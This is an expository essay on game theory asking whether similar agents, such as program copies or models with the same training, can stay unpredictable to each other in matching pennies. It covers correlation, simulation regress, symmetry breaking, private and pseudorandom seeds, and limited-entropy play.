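# Whether correlation between agents limits their ability to act unpredictably

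## Why unpredictability matters in games, and what correlation means

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In some games, a player does well only if the opponent cannot predict their choice. A footballer taking a penalty wants the goalkeeper to dive the wrong way, and an army wants its patrols to avoid ambushes. The usual advice is to choose at random, which works for two strangers who each flip their own coin. It is less clear whether randomizing works for players who resemble each other, such as two running instances of the same program, two language models trained on the same text, or two people with the same habits. The question is how much each can learn about the other's choice by asking what it would do itself.

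### Matching pennies

The simplest contest of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's pick. The matcher wins if the picks are equal, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The table lists the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher picks heads | Mismatcher picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher picks heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
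| **Matcher picks tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the matcher foresees that the mismatcher will pick heads, it picks heads too and collects 1. The mismatcher would do no better with tails, and the matcher does just as badly if the mismatcher foresees its pick. No pair of fixed picks is stable, because in every cell of the table the loser would gain by switching, and the other player would then want to switch too.

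Chance puts an end to the chase. A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities. Let the matcher pick heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, adds the chance that both show heads to the chance that both show tails, and rearranges:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − q + p(2q − 1)

The right-hand side is the matcher's winning rate, and the matcher controls only p. If q is below 1/2, the bracket is negative, so the matcher should set p to 0 and pick tails every time. If q is above 1/2, the matcher should pick heads every time. So if a mismatcher picks heads in 60 percent of rounds, a matcher who knows this averages 0.6 per round and the mismatcher averages 0.4. At q = 1/2 the bracket is zero and p drops out, so the matcher wins half the rounds whatever it does. By the same calculation, a matcher with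 p = 1/2 wins half the rounds whatever the mismatcher does.

Two players who both mix evenly are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This is the game's only equilibrium, because if either player favours one face, the other's best reply is a fixed pick, which gives the first player a reason to change its strategy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may mix.

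Matching pennies also has a value. In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value is the average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, defines it for zero-sum games, whose payoffs add up to zero. The payoffs here add up to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing how to play it. Each player can guarantee 1/2 by mixing evenly. Neither can guarantee more, because the payoffs add up to 1, so the value is 1/2 to each. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that every finite game of this kind has a value if the players may mix.

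The guarantee holds even if the matcher knows the mismatcher's probabilities. The mismatcher still averages 1/2, because knowing that a coin is fair does not help anyone call the toss. But a matcher that could simulate the mismatcher closely enough to learn how the coin landed would win every round.

The guarantee is modest, though, because an even mixer earns 1/2 whether the opponent is brilliant or shows heads every time. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, by Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, starts from the point that it is easy to avoid losses but hard to notice when the opponent has given you a chance to win.

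### Unpredictable to whom?

A player can pick heads and tails equally often and still be easy to predict. Pavlovic and colleagues imagine a player who alternates between heads and tails for forty rounds. Each face comes up half the time, but anyone watching can see what comes next. An opponent who counts pairs of consecutive picks will catch this pattern but miss a slightly longer one, and an opponent who counts triples will miss one longer still. In their hardest example to detect, the player writes out the counting numbers in binary, one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and reads the digits as heads and tails. In the long run, every block of picks turns up as often as it would with a fair coin, so counting blocks of any length will never expose the player, even though a one-line program can predict every pick.

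They conclude that randomness is relative to the tests an opponent can run. The more computing power the opponent has, the fewer sequences count as random. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, defends a related philosophical view. On this view, randomness is a special case of unpredictability, which depends on what someone knows and can compute. Eagle cites the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who had expected randomness to turn out to be "relative to our body of knowledge".

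"Unpredictable" here means unpredictable to a particular opponent. A pick is unpredictable if nothing the opponent knows or can work out lets it guess the pick better than it could from the player's stated probabilities alone. In matching pennies, if the player mixes evenly, the opponent should guess right no more than half the time. The output of a computer's random number generator is unpredictable to a stranger, but anyone who has the seed, the number from which the generator starts, can work it out.

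Players can be unpredictable in this sense without randomizing. Osborne points out that the even mix can also describe a crowd in which half the people always show heads and the other half always show tails, provided that the opponent meets a member of the crowd at random. Someone who knows a member well can predict what that member will show, but a stranger has only an even chance of guessing correctly.

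Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats what an opponent might know as a practical matter. He describes randomizing in games of pure conflict as a way to deny intelligence to an adversary, who might otherwise deduce how the player decides, spot regularities in its past behaviour, or exploit a bias the player does not know it has. Even a fair coin toss gives no protection if the adversary sees the result. In a footnote, Schelling adds that the adversary must also be kept from the mechanism used to make the choice, the procedures for recording and communicating it, and any preparations that follow from it.

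In the economics paper *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, each player assigns some probability to the opponent having found out its mixed strategy. An equilibrium mix can then be interpreted as partly the player's deliberate randomizing and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization the player will use. The opponent in this model may learn the player's probabilities, but not its actual pick. In matching pennies, a player who mixes evenly is no worse off if the opponent learns the probabilities, but would always lose if the opponent learned the pick.

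Similarity between players bears most directly on one of the dangers Schelling lists, that an opponent will deduce what a player is going to do. A very similar opponent may already know how the player decides, without having to watch it for some time first.

### When two choices go together

The formula for the chance of a match multiplies p by q, which is valid only if the two picks are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. Nash explicitly assumed that each participant "acts independently, without collaboration or communication with any of the ...", and he computed payoffs for mixed strategies by multiplying the players' probabilities.

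If the players' picks are not independent, p and q alone no longer determine how often they match. If the picks match in a fraction m of rounds, the matcher earns m per round on average and the mismatcher earns 1 − m, whatever p and q are.

Take m = 0.8, and let each player show heads exactly half the time. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Mismatcher picks heads | Mismatcher picks tails | Total |
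|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher picks heads** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Matcher picks tails** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose also that no round depends on any earlier one. Each player's record, taken alone, then looks like a series of fair coin flips. No amount of computing power would reveal a pattern in either, because neither contains one. Yet over 1,000 rounds the mismatcher wins about 200, rather than the 500 it would expect from the value of the game. The correlation appears only when the two records are compared. When the matcher shows heads, the odds are four to one that the mismatcher does too.

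In a game of pure conflict, whatever one player loses through correlation, the other gains. At m = 0.5 the mismatcher again gets the value of the game, and at m = 0.2 the matcher loses steadily because the picks tend to differ.

The example is consistent with the guarantee. An even mixer is sure of 1/2 whatever the opponent does, as long as the opponent's pick is independent of how the mixer's own coin fell. In the table above the two are correlated, so the mismatcher does worse than 1/2 while playing what looks like a textbook strategy.

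### Similar rules and similar picks

Correlation between agents can mean two things, and much of the disagreement about similar agents comes from confusing them. Policy correlation means that two agents follow the same or similar rules or probabilities, though their random draws may be independent. Action correlation means that their choices match, or differ, more often than they would if drawn independently.

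Two players who each toss their own fair coin have identical policies but no action correlation, and they match half the time. If both players instead show heads 90 percent of the time, again with separate draws, they match at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That is slightly worse for the mismatcher than the 0.8 of the earlier example, but there is still no action correlation because the draws are independent. The mismatcher's problem is bias, and it can bring the match rate back to 1/2 by mixing evenly. In the 0.8 example it already mixes evenly, so it has no bias to correct. You therefore can't tell from a high match rate alone whether a player's problem is bias or correlation.

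The two kinds of correlation also have different sources. In the table below, a "copy" is another running instance of the same program or trained model.

| Source | Policy correlation | Action correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same program | Complete | Complete if the program makes no random draws and both copies receive the same input; none if every pick is a separate fair toss |
| Same training | Often strong, seldom exact | Likely where the trained rules leave little to chance and the inputs are alike |
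| Same seed | Not needed | Strong if both agents turn the seed into a pick in the same way |
| Shared habits | Partial | Arises when the same cue sets off the same habit in both |
| One agent predicts the other | Not needed | As strong as the predictions are accurate |

A seed that two agents can both read is an example of shared randomness. Private randomness comes from a source that the opponent can neither see nor reproduce. Two copies of a program that chooses using random numbers will make the same choice every time if they start from the same seed, even though each copy's choices look random to an outsider.

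Habits can produce the same effect without any machinery. Two people might each fall into picking heads when the last car to pass was dark and tails when it was light. If dark and light cars come by equally often and in no particular order, each person's choices look random, but their choices match whenever they watch the same road.

Two agents' actions can be closely correlated even if they decide by unrelated methods. For example, a forecaster might study a player and match its picks using a method that has nothing in common with the player's.

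### Correlation without causation

One player's pick doesn't have to cause the other's in any of these cases. The two people by the road don't influence each other, because the passing cars determine both picks. A shared seed and shared training work the same way. Even a successful forecaster usually acts on facts about the player that were true before the player chose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard illustration, in which two players who know they are psychological twins must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If one twin cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate, because the two have no contact.

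Philosophers disagree about which of these properties should guide a choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, so neither twin should cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so each twin should cooperate if the resemblance is close enough and the payoffs are right.

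Evidential and causal reasoning can assign different expected values to the same pick in matching pennies. Suppose a mismatcher in the m = 0.8 game believes that the match rate will hold whichever face it picks. On evidential reasoning, heads has an expected value of 0.2, because picking heads indicates that the rival has probably picked heads too, and tails has the same value for the same reason. On causal reasoning, the mismatcher can't influence the rival's pick, which is equally likely to be either face, so heads and tails each have an expected value of 0.5. Neither method favours one face over the other here, and the disagreement affects the mismatcher's choice only when the payoffs or the options are less even. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each player's acts are best given what they indicate about the other player, extends evidential reasoning to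 whole games.

Ordinary game theory already relies on a kind of resemblance between players. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that common knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality is not enough to show that players will reach a game's only Nash equilibrium. The argument also seems to need the assumption that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its conclusion. In matching pennies, a matcher who replicates a deliberation that ends in "heads" wins, but a rival who replicates one that ends in "toss a fair coin" learns nothing it can use.

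Some hold that similar agents cannot surprise each other, because the reasoning that leads one to a choice will lead the other to expect it. Others reply that private randomness lets them do so, since two agents that reason identically can still get different results when each flips its own coin. A third view is that when choices are correlated, an agent's own choice is evidence about its rival's, and the agent should take this into account when deciding.

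## The view that similar agents cannot surprise each other

A program run twice from the same starting state, on the same input and without random draws, gives the same output both times. At each step the two runs are in the same state and read the same input, so they move to the same next state. If an agent is a program of this kind, its copy will do whatever the agent does under these conditions. Making the program cleverer doesn't let the agent surprise its copy, because the copy gets the same improvement.

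Some decision theorists build this view into their account of rational choice. A superrational player, in Douglas Hofstadter's term, assumes that any other superrational player facing the same problem will reach the same answer, and chooses accordingly. The forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes such a player meeting an exact copy of itself in two games. In the first, both players score a point if they pick the same face of a penny. The copies both choose heads for an arbitrary reason, such as alphabetical order, and always win. In the second, both score only if their picks differ. The copies always lose this game unless each tosses a coin, in which case they win half the time. If their surroundings are so alike that the coins also land the same way, they lose whatever they do.

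The two games are formally identical, because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the first into the second. The post concludes that superrational reasoning has to treat options differently depending on their names. A commenter familiar with distributed computing, the study of many processors working together, replied that the games pose different problems, because one requires agreement and the other requires symmetry breaking, which can be much harder.

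The commenter seems right. Suppose each copy sits at a console with two buttons, and an engineer rewires one console so that its "heads" button shows tails. If both copies press "heads", the consoles show different faces. Being copies ensures only that they press the same button, and the wiring determines whether the faces match.

The second game is the important one for contests, even though its players are partners. They can't make different picks even when both want to. A mismatcher in matching pennies is in no better position, because its rival wants the picks to match.

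### Angluin's result

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that, in many networks, the copies can't sort this out by communicating. She considered processors that all run the same deterministic program, have no names or serial numbers, and must pass messages to choose one of themselves as leader, with the rest as followers.

Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, give Angluin's argument for a ring of four processors running the same program to choose one leader. Each processor starts in the same state as the one opposite it. Its two neighbours are also opposite each other, so opposite processors receive the same messages and enter the same next state. If one concludes that it is the leader, so does the other. Either the ring gets two leaders or the program never finishes.

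Boldi, Shammah and colleagues describe the general form of the theorem in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*. If you can fold a network onto a smaller one so that every processor's immediate connections look the same as before, no deterministic program can elect a leader in the original network. A ring of four folds onto a ring of two, and every ring whose size is not a prime number can be folded in the same way.

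The smallest network, a single pair of linked processors, is an exception. Boldi and colleagues point out that the pair can elect a leader if only one processor acts at a time, though not if both act in lockstep. Whatever decides which one goes first breaks the symmetry. This doesn't help in matching pennies, where neither player sees the other's pick before choosing. Even if the players could exchange messages, an exact copy would gain nothing from one. As the forum poster explained in the replies, you could ask yourself what you would send, and you would know what you were about to receive.

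Engineers who train teams of software agents face the same obstacle, because they often give every agent a copy of one learned policy. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tried several training methods on a game that pays two agents only if they choose different actions. The deterministic methods succeeded about half the time, no better than choosing at random. Two agents get that result if they share a policy's probabilities but draw from them separately, and they would score zero if both always took the policy's most probable action. A version in which the agents drew random numbers and compared them succeeded every time.

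All these results require identical inputs as well as identical programs. If one copy is told that it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2, their program can include the rule "player 1 picks heads, player 2 picks tails", and they will differ every time while following the same rule. One reply to the forum post proposed this. The author responded that twins who can see their numbers need not act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. This weakens arguments from similarity, since almost any difference in what two copies see could serve as a player number.

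### Copies in the same role

Suppose the inputs really are identical. Whether the copies lose anything by being unable to surprise each other then depends on the game.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same options and the same aims. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Two copies of a deterministic program make the same throw as each other in every round, so they always draw, even if the program only throws rock.

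The same holds in every symmetric game of pure conflict. Let u(a, b) be a player's payoff from playing a when its opponent plays b. The opponent gets u(b, a), and the two payoffs add up to zero, so u(a, b) = −u(b, a). If both play a, then u(a, a) = −u(a, a), so u(a, a) = 0.

Zero is also the value of the game. If one player could guarantee more than zero, the other could too, by playing the same way, and the payoffs would no longer add up to zero. So a copy that is completely predictable to its twin gets exactly what an ideal randomizer could guarantee. Randomizing would not change the copies' average payoff, because two players who choose their moves with the same probabilities win and lose equally often.

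Predicting the other copy's move doesn't help, for the same reason. If a copy expects rock and switches to paper, its twin makes the same switch and they still tie. Predictability does hurt the program against other opponents, since one who notices that it always throws rock can win every round.

### Copies in opposite roles

Matching pennies is different because the two players have opposite goals. If the copies don't know which role they have, they show the same face, so the matcher wins every round and the mismatcher gets 0 instead of the game's value of 1/2.

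Usually, though, players know their roles, so the copies receive different inputs. In a single round, all that matters about a deterministic program is which face it shows as matcher and which it shows as mismatcher. The matcher wins if the two faces are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Two copies of a program that ignores past rounds will therefore average 1/2 each if they swap roles after every round, whichever faces the program shows, but if they keep their roles, the same copy will lose every time.

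That copy can try to fix this by running the program with its rival's input and responding to the face that comes out, but its rival can do the same.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the extreme case of two deterministic programs that have unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If both programs predicted correctly and responded as well as possible in matching pennies, each would show a fixed face that it could not gain by changing. No pair of faces meets that condition, so in every round at least one program must predict wrongly, fail to reach a prediction, or fail to act on its prediction.

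If each program simply runs the other, neither ever makes a prediction, because the matcher runs the mismatcher, which runs the matcher, and so on without end. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine familiar with its opponent's design can predict it perfectly, but can't do this "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". A program that runs its opponent's whole computation and then makes its pick takes more steps than its opponent. The matcher and mismatcher can't both do this, since each would have to take more steps than the other.

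Real programs can't simulate each other forever. Suppose a program at depth 0 shows heads without simulating its rival, and at every greater depth it simulates its rival at one depth less and responds to the result.

| Depth | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Winner if both stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | matcher |
| 1 | heads | tails | mismatcher |
| 2 | tails | tails | matcher |
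| 3 | tails | heads | mismatcher |
| 4 | heads | heads | matcher |

A player wins by going exactly one level deeper than its rival. For example, a matcher at depth 3 beats a mismatcher at depth 2, and a mismatcher at depth 3 beats a matcher at depth 2. Copies with equal computing budgets stop at the same depth, and the winner depends on whether that depth is odd or even. A player can also go too deep. A matcher at depth 2 shows tails and loses to a mismatcher at depth 0, because it modelled a deeper rival than the one it faces. Extra computing power helps only if the player uses it to simulate its actual rival.

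In the 1960s, Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, because a person who wants to avoid being predicted can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations against each other. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given avoider, some predictor could finish, and the same is true with the roles reversed, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other.

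In matching pennies, the predictor is the matcher and the avoider is the mismatcher. If only the predictor finishes its calculation, it wins. If the avoider completes its copy of the prediction, it does something else and wins. If neither finishes, both players guess. Lewis and Richardson show that Scriven's argument still fails without any limits on calculation, because two players who each refuse to stop before the other will calculate forever.

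The claim that similar agents cannot surprise each other is too strong for matching pennies. Even when two deterministic copies run the same code and know it fully, one of them mispredicts the other in every round they finish. But nothing about the program protects the losing copy from a rival with slightly more time.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the regress by allowing chance. They imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. The oracle correctly answers whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than p, except that it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. A program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite no longer causes a contradiction, and instead outputs 1 half the time. Two agents that choose their best actions with the oracle's help play a Nash equilibrium,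 so in matching pennies each plays heads and tails with equal probability. The oracle makes a fresh draw for every question, which gives the two agents the equivalent of private coins.

### Partial resemblance

Exact copies are a special case. For agents that are only similar, the weaker claim is that asking "What would I do?" predicts a rival's actions better than a blind guess.

Suppose that in a fraction s of rounds, the same cue gives both players the same first inclination, and that in the other rounds their inclinations are independent and equally likely to be heads or tails. Their inclinations then agree at a rate of

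s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

With s = 0.2, that is 0.6, so without studying its rival, a matcher that follows its first inclination will win 60 percent of rounds against a mismatcher that does the same.

But the mismatcher can introspect too. If it reverses its own first inclination, the match rate falls to 0.4. If the matcher expects this and also reverses, the rate returns to 0.6. The same regress results, with less at stake. Resemblance determines how much the better forecaster can gain, here 0.1 per round, but not which player that will be. Introspection is good evidence about a rival's first inclination but weaker evidence about its final pick, which also depends on how many times the rival has second-guessed itself.

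### Foster and Young's theorem

A theorem in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) is the main result against the hope that repeated play might settle the matter by letting each player learn how far the other thinks.

They begin with matching pennies played for a dollar, where they see no difficulty. Both players know the payoffs and the only equilibrium, so each can correctly predict that the other will choose heads or tails with equal probability, but not which one the other will choose. They then replace the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, so that neither player knows how much the other values each result.

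A small change to the standard payoffs has the same effect. Suppose the mismatcher gets 1 for winning with heads and 1.02 for winning with tails, and only the mismatcher knows this. If it thinks the matcher will show heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 1.02p for tails and 1 − p for heads. These are equal only when p is 1/2.02, or about 0.495. For any other p, including 0.5, one face is strictly better, and a perfectly rational player is certain to choose it.

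This leads to a contradiction if both players forecast well:

1. If one player is going to pick a face for certain, a good forecaster on the other side will expect it and pick its own best reply for certain.
2. Both players would then be making fixed picks that are best replies to each other, or nearly so, and no such pair exists.
3. So at least one player must be mixing, which a perfectly rational player does only if its two options are exactly equal in value.
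4. After any finite number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, and so only finitely many forecasts the player could have reached. If its payoffs came from a continuous range, the chance that they make the options exactly equal at one of those forecasts is zero.

This version of the argument, which builds on earlier work by the economist James Jordan, covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. The proof is longer because such players might use complicated conditional strategies. Each player can secure roughly the value of the game by choosing each face with equal probability, and if both forecast well, neither can expect to get much more than that. But a good forecaster would gain a lot against a player who was nearly certain to pick one face, so both players must keep a substantial probability on each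 face for many rounds in a row. That again requires an exact tie, which has probability zero.

The full theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability. Before play begins, a small random amount alters each payoff, independently of the others, and each player sees only its own payoffs. The players then repeat the same game forever and see all past actions. They are perfectly rational and forecast from observed actions alone. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles close to an equilibrium.

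"Learning to predict" is a fairly generous standard. A player meets it if the average squared gap between the probabilities it forecasts and the ones its rival uses shrinks to zero. The player can still make occasional bad forecasts, and it doesn't have to guess the rival's actual choice. How often the forecasts go wrong is less clear. In the abstract of the working paper, Foster and Young say that someone is badly mistaken in almost every period, but in the abstract of the published version they say "a positive fraction of the time". The theorem supports the weaker wording, because it shows only that the average error doesn't shrink to zero.

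### What the theorem leaves standing

For similar agents, the most important condition is that the payoffs are independent. Foster and Young use it to conclude that a player can learn nothing about its rival's payoffs from its own, and so must rely on past actions. But a copy that slightly prefers winning with tails can ask whether it would have the same preference in the other role, and the answer is evidence about its twin that it could not get from any record of play. If resemblance reveals the payoffs completely, the players are back in the game for a dollar, where the difficulty does not arise.

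Introspection could also correct a mistake that Foster and Young describe, following the economist John Nachbar. Suppose two players each treat the other as a coin of unknown bias and update their estimates after every round. Each expects its rival to randomize, but always picks the face that currently looks better. A player that examined its own behaviour would see that the coin model doesn't fit itself, and would have reason to doubt that the model fits a similar rival.

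The proof also depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. In the example above, a mismatcher that forecasts 0.5 gets 0.51 from tails and 0.505 from mixing evenly. An agent willing to give up 0.005 points can therefore mix, and the step that requires an exact tie does not apply to it.

A closely related question is whether players can learn to predict each other. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule do so if those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. It was hard to find a large set of strategies that also includes the best replies to beliefs about that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) built one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, using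 the oracle described earlier. The set contains every strategy a computer could follow, and when players with suitable beliefs over it repeat a known game, their play approaches an equilibrium. An ordinary computer can approximate the strategies in the set but can't run all of them exactly.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's impossibility theorem. Their players have private payoffs drawn from a continuous range, and the theorem allows exceptions of probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues prove their result about Bayesian players for a known game. For unknown games, they use players who pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely they think it is, and act as if it were true. These players are not the exact optimizers the impossibility proof requires.

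In matching pennies, that equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability, so players who learn to predict each other in this way still win only about half the rounds.

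## The view that private randomness restores unpredictability

If two copies of a program play matching pennies and each chooses by tossing its own fair coin, their policies are identical but their picks are independent. Each copy therefore gets the value of the game on average, even though the other knows its code.

If either player has a private coin to toss, that is enough to make their picks independent. It also keeps mutual simulation from leading to a regress, because a copy that simulates its rival finds that the rival will toss a coin, and simulating more deeply adds nothing.

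Someone who believes that similar agents cannot surprise each other can accept all this, because that claim was about programs that make no random draws or make the same ones. The disagreement is over whether similar agents can make random draws that are hidden from each other, and whether they have any reason to do so.

### What a simulation reveals

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two things that a simulator might learn. In its example, Bob sends a robot to play a game against Alice, who can pay a fee to analyse the robot first. She learns the probabilities with which the robot will act if the simulation is mixed-strategy, and the exact action it will take if the simulation is pure-strategy. Either way, she then plays her best reply.

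Their example is rock-paper-scissors. Bob's robot, Uniform-bot, uses an internal random number generator to make each throw with probability 1/3. Mixed-strategy simulation tells Alice only these probabilities, which don't help her because every throw does equally well against them. Pure-strategy simulation tells her the actual throw, so she wins every time.

Let u(a, b) be Alice's payoff when she plays a and the robot plays b, let E be the average over the robot's random choice of b, and let c be the fee. Alice's expected payoffs are then:

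- mixed-strategy simulation: max over a of E[u(a, b)], minus c
- pure-strategy simulation: E[max over a of u(a, b)], minus c

A player who simulates her rival's mixed strategy chooses one reply to the whole mixture, while pure-strategy simulation lets her choose a separate reply to each action. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and her rival shows heads with probability q. Before the simulation fee, mixed-strategy simulation earns her an average of q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, and pure-strategy simulation earns her 1. The rival gains the difference by keeping its coin hidden. This is 0.5 per round if the rival mixes evenly, 0.4 if it mixes 60/40, and nothing if it always shows the same face.

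Kovařík and colleagues point out that Alice can apply both kinds of simulation to the same robot. Which kind she has depends on whether she can predict the robot's source of randomness. Earlier work had assumed that she could, which they think is often unrealistic for AI agents. (Most of their results are about games of trust, where a player may want to be predictable.)

Timing also matters, because a random choice protects an agent only if it happens after the rival last looks inside the agent, or somewhere the rival can't look. Suppose Bob rolls a die at home and, depending on the result, sends Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, each of which can make only one throw. Alice faces the same probabilities as before, but now both kinds of simulation reveal the throw, because Bob rolled the die before she looked. The same is true of copies if their developer makes a random choice while building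 the program and stores the result in it, since every copy then contains that result.

### What the coin must be like

Most programs don't have a coin. They calculate their random numbers from a seed, and a rival might be able to repeat the calculation.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, considers two robots that play ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls clap and jump, one trying to land on the same foot as the other and the other trying to avoid it. The robots can see each other's programs. Each might run a calculation that mimics chance, but a powerful enough observer could run it too and predict the move. True randomness seems to prevent this, and Gibbard adds that "opaque pseudo-randomizers", robots that hide their calculations from each other, seem to as well. A player therefore needs secrecy, which can come from physical chance or from other sources such as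 a hidden calculation.

Cryptographers usually make the calculation public and keep only the seed secret. How well this works depends on the opponent's computing power. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, describe how an opponent with unlimited power would play:

1. It lists every seed the player could have started from.
2. Before each round, it works out which face the player would show under each seed still on the list, and bets on the more common face.
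3. After the round, it crosses out every seed that gave the wrong face.

Each time the opponent guesses wrong, it rules out at least half of the remaining possible seeds. A seed of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so the opponent can guess wrong at most k times, however long the game lasts. Budinich and Fortnow prove a bound on the average which implies that the player can expect to win at most k/2 rounds, or 64 rounds with a 128-bit seed.

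But a list of 2¹²⁸ seeds is far too long for any real opponent to search. A machine that tested a trillion seeds a second would need about ten billion billion years. Cryptographic pseudorandom generators rely on such limits on an opponent's computing power. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, trace the idea to Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, who required that no efficient method can predict the next bit of output from the earlier ones. An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Andrew Yao showed that output meets this standard exactly when no efficient test can tell it from true coin flips. Later work established that such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions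 exist, though much of cryptography depends on them.

Budinich and Fortnow carry this over to matching pennies. Two players who must both compute efficiently can come very close to equilibrium over n rounds with far fewer than n random bits, for instance the square root of n when n is large, if and only if one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that one-way functions are also necessary for this saving in all other repeated two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium requires randomizing. Without such functions, an efficient opponent could reconstruct a short seed from the player's moves and use it to win more than the value of the game, though the paper leaves open how much more.

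These results are encouraging for copies. A little extra computing time can decide the winner when two deterministic programs simulate each other, but it makes practically no difference against a secret seed. Copies can also safely use the same generator, because its security doesn't depend on hiding the method.

But they can easily end up with the same seed. If someone copies a program while it is running, the copy includes the generator's current state, and both programs produce the same numbers until one takes in something new. Engineers often fix a seed so that they can repeat a run exactly. Other programs take the seed from the clock. If the clock counts in seconds and a rival knows to within an hour when such a program started, the rival has only 3,600 seeds to list, which any laptop can handle. By the halving argument, the rival will then guess wrong at most 11 times.

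Physical sources avoid this problem because circuits that measure electrical noise give different readings on different machines, even when the machines run identical software. Operating systems commonly collect such noise and use it to seed a generator, which can produce many numbers from a small amount of noise.

Copies can also stay unpredictable without discarding the randomness they share. Suppose a copy adds a shared bit to a private fair bit and shows heads if the sum is even. It shows heads half the time whatever the shared bit is, so knowing only the shared bit doesn't help a rival predict its choice.

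### When randomness is scarce

Against an opponent powerful enough to predict pseudorandom numbers, a player has to rely on truly random bits. It may not have enough of them for every round, so it has to decide how to use them.

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For a player who shows heads with probability q, it is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a fixed choice has none. Neyman and Okada, who also studied repeated games with limited randomness, explain entropy as roughly the number of bits needed to encode the result. If each bit takes resources to produce, entropy measures the expected resources needed to randomize.

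Gossner and Vieille (2002), in *How to play with a biased coin?*, studied a player whose only randomness is a private source that it observes once per round, against an opponent who can randomize freely. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, restate the result with a simpler proof and apply it to matching pennies. In that game, if the source supplies h bits of randomness per round, with h at most 1, the most the player can guarantee in the long run is an average payoff of h/2 per round.

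In a single round, a player who shows heads with probability q, where q is at most 1/2, can guarantee only q, because an opponent who knows the mix will bet on tails. A lopsided mix uses more randomness relative to what it guarantees. A 20/80 mix uses 0.72 bits to guarantee 0.20, while a fair toss uses 1 bit to guarantee 0.50. So the player does better to use its bits on fair tosses and be completely predictable in the other rounds.

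| Bits per round | Mix with that entropy | Guarantee from using that mix every round | Guarantee from saving bits for fair tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 40/60 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.72 | 20/80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 11/89 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0/100 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for half a bit, the player has 500 fair flips over 1,000 rounds. If it uses them in 500 rounds, it wins about 250 of those and may lose all the others, an average of 0.25 wins per round. This holds even if the opponent knows which rounds use the flips. If the player spreads the same randomness evenly, as an 11/89 mix in every round, it can count on only about 110 wins. In general, the long-run guarantee is the smallest concave function that is never below the one-round guarantee. In matching pennies, that function is the straight line h/2.

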